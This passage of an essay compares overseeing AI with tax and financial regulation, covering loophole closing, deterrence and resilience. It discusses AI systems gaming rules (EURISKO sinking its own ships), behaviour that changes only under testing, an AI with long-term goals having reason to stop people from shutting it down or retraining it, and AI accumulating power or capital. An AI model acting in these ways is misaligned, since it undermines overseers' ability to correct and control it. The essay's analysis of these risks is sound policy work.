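Wentworth replied that training selects for outputs that people like and puts no direct pressure on the thinking behind them. He added that people who replace something hard to observe with something easy to measure are usually wrong about what they are measuring. The essay's defender compared training to teaching algebra. A teacher can't see understanding either, but has good reason to believe the student has learned something after setting harder problems, asking for essays and leaving the room.

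The comparison works well for ability and less well for motives. A student can't fake the ability to solve hard equations for long without acquiring it, but an employee can act loyal for years without being loyal. Still, repeated tests of behaviour give some evidence about motives, and Wentworth seems too quick to treat that evidence as worthless.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more optimistic. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they describe deception as an important but manageable engineering problem. They expect AI to improve both deception and its detection. They also point out that a developer can examine the inside of its own system, which a tax inspector can't do with a taxpayer. How much that helps depends on how well researchers learn to interpret what they find.

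### Closing loopholes fast enough

In the earlier model, losses stay level if the time to closure falls by the same factor as the launch rate rises. If launches double every year, the overseer has to halve its closing time every year, which no legislature does. An overseer that starts out taking four years to close a scheme would have to do it in about six and a half weeks after five years of doubling, and in less than two weeks after seven.

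AI developers have an advantage over tax authorities. When Congress closes a shelter, each taxpayer's adviser starts looking for another, but a developer that retrains a model can update every copy it runs, possibly within days. The experiments on training showed, though, that a quick patch can fix behaviour in the test and leave it unchanged elsewhere. The developer also can't update copies that other people have downloaded.

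Governments face a harder problem. Companies have already worked around rules about AI, using ordinary human engineers. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced chips that could exchange data above a certain speed. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, designed the A800 and H800 to fall below the limit. A year later the government rewrote the rule to cover them, and Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the new rule. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 too. The government took about a year or longer to respond each time, even though the market had one dominant supplier that officials could easily watch.

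AI could help either side in such a contest. Governments have some large advantages:

- They decide what counts as winning. They can create specialised tribunals or ban an activity unless they have licensed it.
- They can spend months attacking a draft law with the best available model before anyone outside has seen it.
- Rich governments can outspend most of the people they regulate, and may be able to secure early access to new models.

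Gamers adopt new tools faster than public bodies do, and they can read the published rules while officials can't see their plans. AI also makes legal advice cheap, so people who could never afford a clever adviser may start looking for loopholes in parts of the law that nobody has seriously tested. An AI company would be in an especially strong position because it could use its own product to develop legal arguments against regulating that product.

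Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) describe another imbalance in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*. The authorities have to patrol the whole financial system, while an attacker needs to find only one weak point in it.

Broad standards reduce that imbalance, because a judge can reject a scheme that nobody foresaw. But judges can hear only so many cases. If AI produced 1,000 different arrangements that each deserved a two-week hearing, a single court would need 38 years to hear them all. Governments could hire more judges, or let AI systems decide the simpler cases if the public would accept that. Optimism about law therefore depends on institutions changing a good deal, because gamers have the advantage in speed and number under the current ones.

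*Radical Optionality* argues that governments will need years to build the capacity to govern AI that transforms society, so they must start before it exists. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that slow regulation is a problem, but they think organisations adopt AI slowly in important work, which gives regulators some time. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both that advanced AI will spread slowly and that its progress has strict speed limits.

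Even fast patching sometimes isn't enough. Danielsson and Uthemann recall EURISKO, an AI program from the early 1980s that designed fleets for a naval wargame. It beat its human competitors partly by sinking its own slowest ships, which let the rest of the fleet manoeuvre. The organisers changed the rules after each of its three victories, and finally solved the problem by telling its creator, Douglas Lenat, that he and the program were no longer welcome. A tax authority can't expel its taxpayers, and AI developers and their customers can stop using a system only for as long as they can manage without it.

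### Fear of punishment and a stake in the system

A penalty deters someone if its size multiplied by the chance of getting caught exceeds what they expect to gain. If a scheme earns $10 million and the penalty is $100 million, the overseer has to catch more than one gamer in ten. If better technology helps gamers avoid detection and the overseer catches only one in fifty, the penalty has to exceed $500 million.

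This still works on the people and companies behind AI systems. Narayanan and Kapoor point to self-driving cars, where safer companies have done better commercially. Cruise fell behind its cautious rival Waymo partly because regulators revoked Cruise's licence, and safety problems contributed to Uber's failure in the business. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with social media, where harm is much harder to trace to a product and regulators were slow to act. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI to make harm harder to trace in finance too, because a trader whose program breaks the law can say that nobody intended it to.

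A company also can't lose more than it owns. Suppose an AI company worth $1 trillion can earn an extra $20 billion by taking a shortcut that has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $10 billion, so it still expects to profit. Narayanan and Kapoor accept a version of this point. They say the eventual bankruptcy of a very powerful company would be little comfort if the company also destroyed civilisation, and they recommend preventing such concentrations of power.

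Punishing the AI system itself is different because it has no savings or professional licence to lose. Developers can penalise behaviour during training, and in the experiment by Wang and colleagues, frequent small penalties worked better than rare large ones. Such penalties change what the system tends to do, which isn't the same as making it afraid. Barak and Edelman still think it is too early to conclude that deterrence can't work on AI. A threat to shut down or retrain a system might influence it if it made long-term plans. But such a system would also have a reason to stop people from carrying out the threat, so this deterrence depends on the overseer staying in control.

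A stake in the system was probably never a strong restraint, even on people. Every bank that set up a conduit before 2007 depended on the survival of the financial system. They set them up anyway, because each bank kept all the profit from its own conduit and bore only part of the risk it created.

Today's AI systems depend on people for electricity, computer chips and repairs, but there is little reason to think this dependence guides their behaviour. If Barak and Edelman are right that developers can build powerful systems with only short-term goals, those systems won't try to take over the world or to keep the tax system running. Whether they exploited a loophole would depend on how well it served the task at hand.

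A much stronger system with long-term goals might resemble a tax avoider more closely. Hanson mentions the familiar concern that AIs more useful than people could earn and save until they owned most of the world's capital. Such owners would still want courts to protect property, but they would have less reason to protect the people using those courts, especially once machines could do the work they had needed people for.

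### Whether the damage stays repairable

Damage from AI systems has so far been repairable. Narayanan and Kapoor think it can stay that way if governments invest in resilience, the capacity to limit harm and recover from it. They recommend defences outside the AI model. For example, a system should have access only to the tools it needs, and a circuit breaker should halt it when it crosses a safety limit. Financial controls and safety regulations add further protection.

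They also argue that an AI will have to prove itself in minor jobs before anyone gives it major ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignores traffic laws, its owners will shut it down long before it runs anything important. They therefore call catastrophic misalignment (an AI causing disaster by acting against its developer's or user's intent) a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that further research could settle the matter.

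This is convincing for systems that misunderstand instructions, since misunderstandings usually show up early. It is less convincing for a system that behaves well only because people are in charge, which Karnofsky calls the King Lear problem. AI Futures Project also rejects the claim that controlling AI systems is enough if their aims are wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, although some of the least repairable accidents could happen there.

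*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), their follow-up essay, uses the history of computer security to defend resilience. For years, programs that anyone could download have been better than people at finding software flaws. Society coped because defenders used the same programs, had better access to their own systems and improved the way they distributed fixes. Few people now think governments should have banned the programs.

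The essay also concedes that, for a time, teenagers could bring down major websites. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect the transition to AI to be smooth by default, and they think hospitals, schools and power grids are at real risk because many have weak defences. They call the US government's efforts at resilience underwhelming. They oppose relying mainly on restricting access to AI, partly because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. But if that is right, governments have only months to prepare for each new danger, and so far they have not used such time well.

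AI may help overseers least where the damage would be greatest. Danielsson and Uthemann compare the jobs that financial authorities do, and find that the conditions which suit AI become scarcer as the stakes rise:

| Task | Data to learn from | Objectives | Cost of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fraud and protecting consumers | Ample | Clear | Small |
| Routine risk management | Ample | Mostly clear | Moderate |
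| Dealing with a small bank's failure | Limited | Clear | Moderate |
| Dealing with a large bank's failure | Rare | Complex | Severe |
| Managing a global crisis | Very rare or absent | Complex and conflicting | Very severe |

A supervisor checking for fraud makes many similar decisions and soon learns which were wrong. But a typical rich country has a systemic banking crisis about once in 43 years, so most senior officials deal with one in a career. Each crisis also differs in its details from the last, partly because supervisors would have prevented it if they had known what to watch for. The goals can also change during a crisis. When Credit Suisse collapsed in 2023, Switzerland changed its law to get the rescue through, and nobody could have programmed that objective in advance.

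This argument applies best to systems that learn a task from many examples of it. Current language models can also draw on histories, legal judgments and memoirs of earlier crises, as officials do, so the shortage of data may matter less than it did in 2023. Danielsson and Uthemann already expected AI to be very useful for quickly testing possible responses. The other difficulties remain, because crises are still rare and only politicians have the authority to decide who bears the losses.

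AI could make a crisis worse. If banks and supervisors rely on similar models from a few suppliers, they will tend to misjudge the same risks, and the banks will tend to sell the same assets at the same moment. In the meantime, AI would catch more fraud and routine rule-breaking. Yearly losses could fall for decades while the worst possible loss grew, and the usual statistics would show only the fall in yearly losses.

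Authorities may also lose the ability to manage without AI. Danielsson and Uthemann expect them to trust it with small decisions first, then with larger ones as it performs well, until switching it off would stop essential work. That would weaken the protection that mattered most in the 2008 rescue, the authorities' power to borrow and create money without relying on the failed models. Christiano's scenario, which Hanson quotes, includes a point at which "we could not recover from a correlated automation failure".

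Suppose an authority can repair £300 billion of damage, but AI systems do the work behind two-thirds of that capacity. If those systems fail, it can repair only £100 billion. In the earlier model, it would then not survive a £200 billion disaster that it could otherwise have survived. An authority could protect itself by keeping enough trained people to run its essential functions without AI, but it would have to pay them through many quiet years when they seemed unnecessary.
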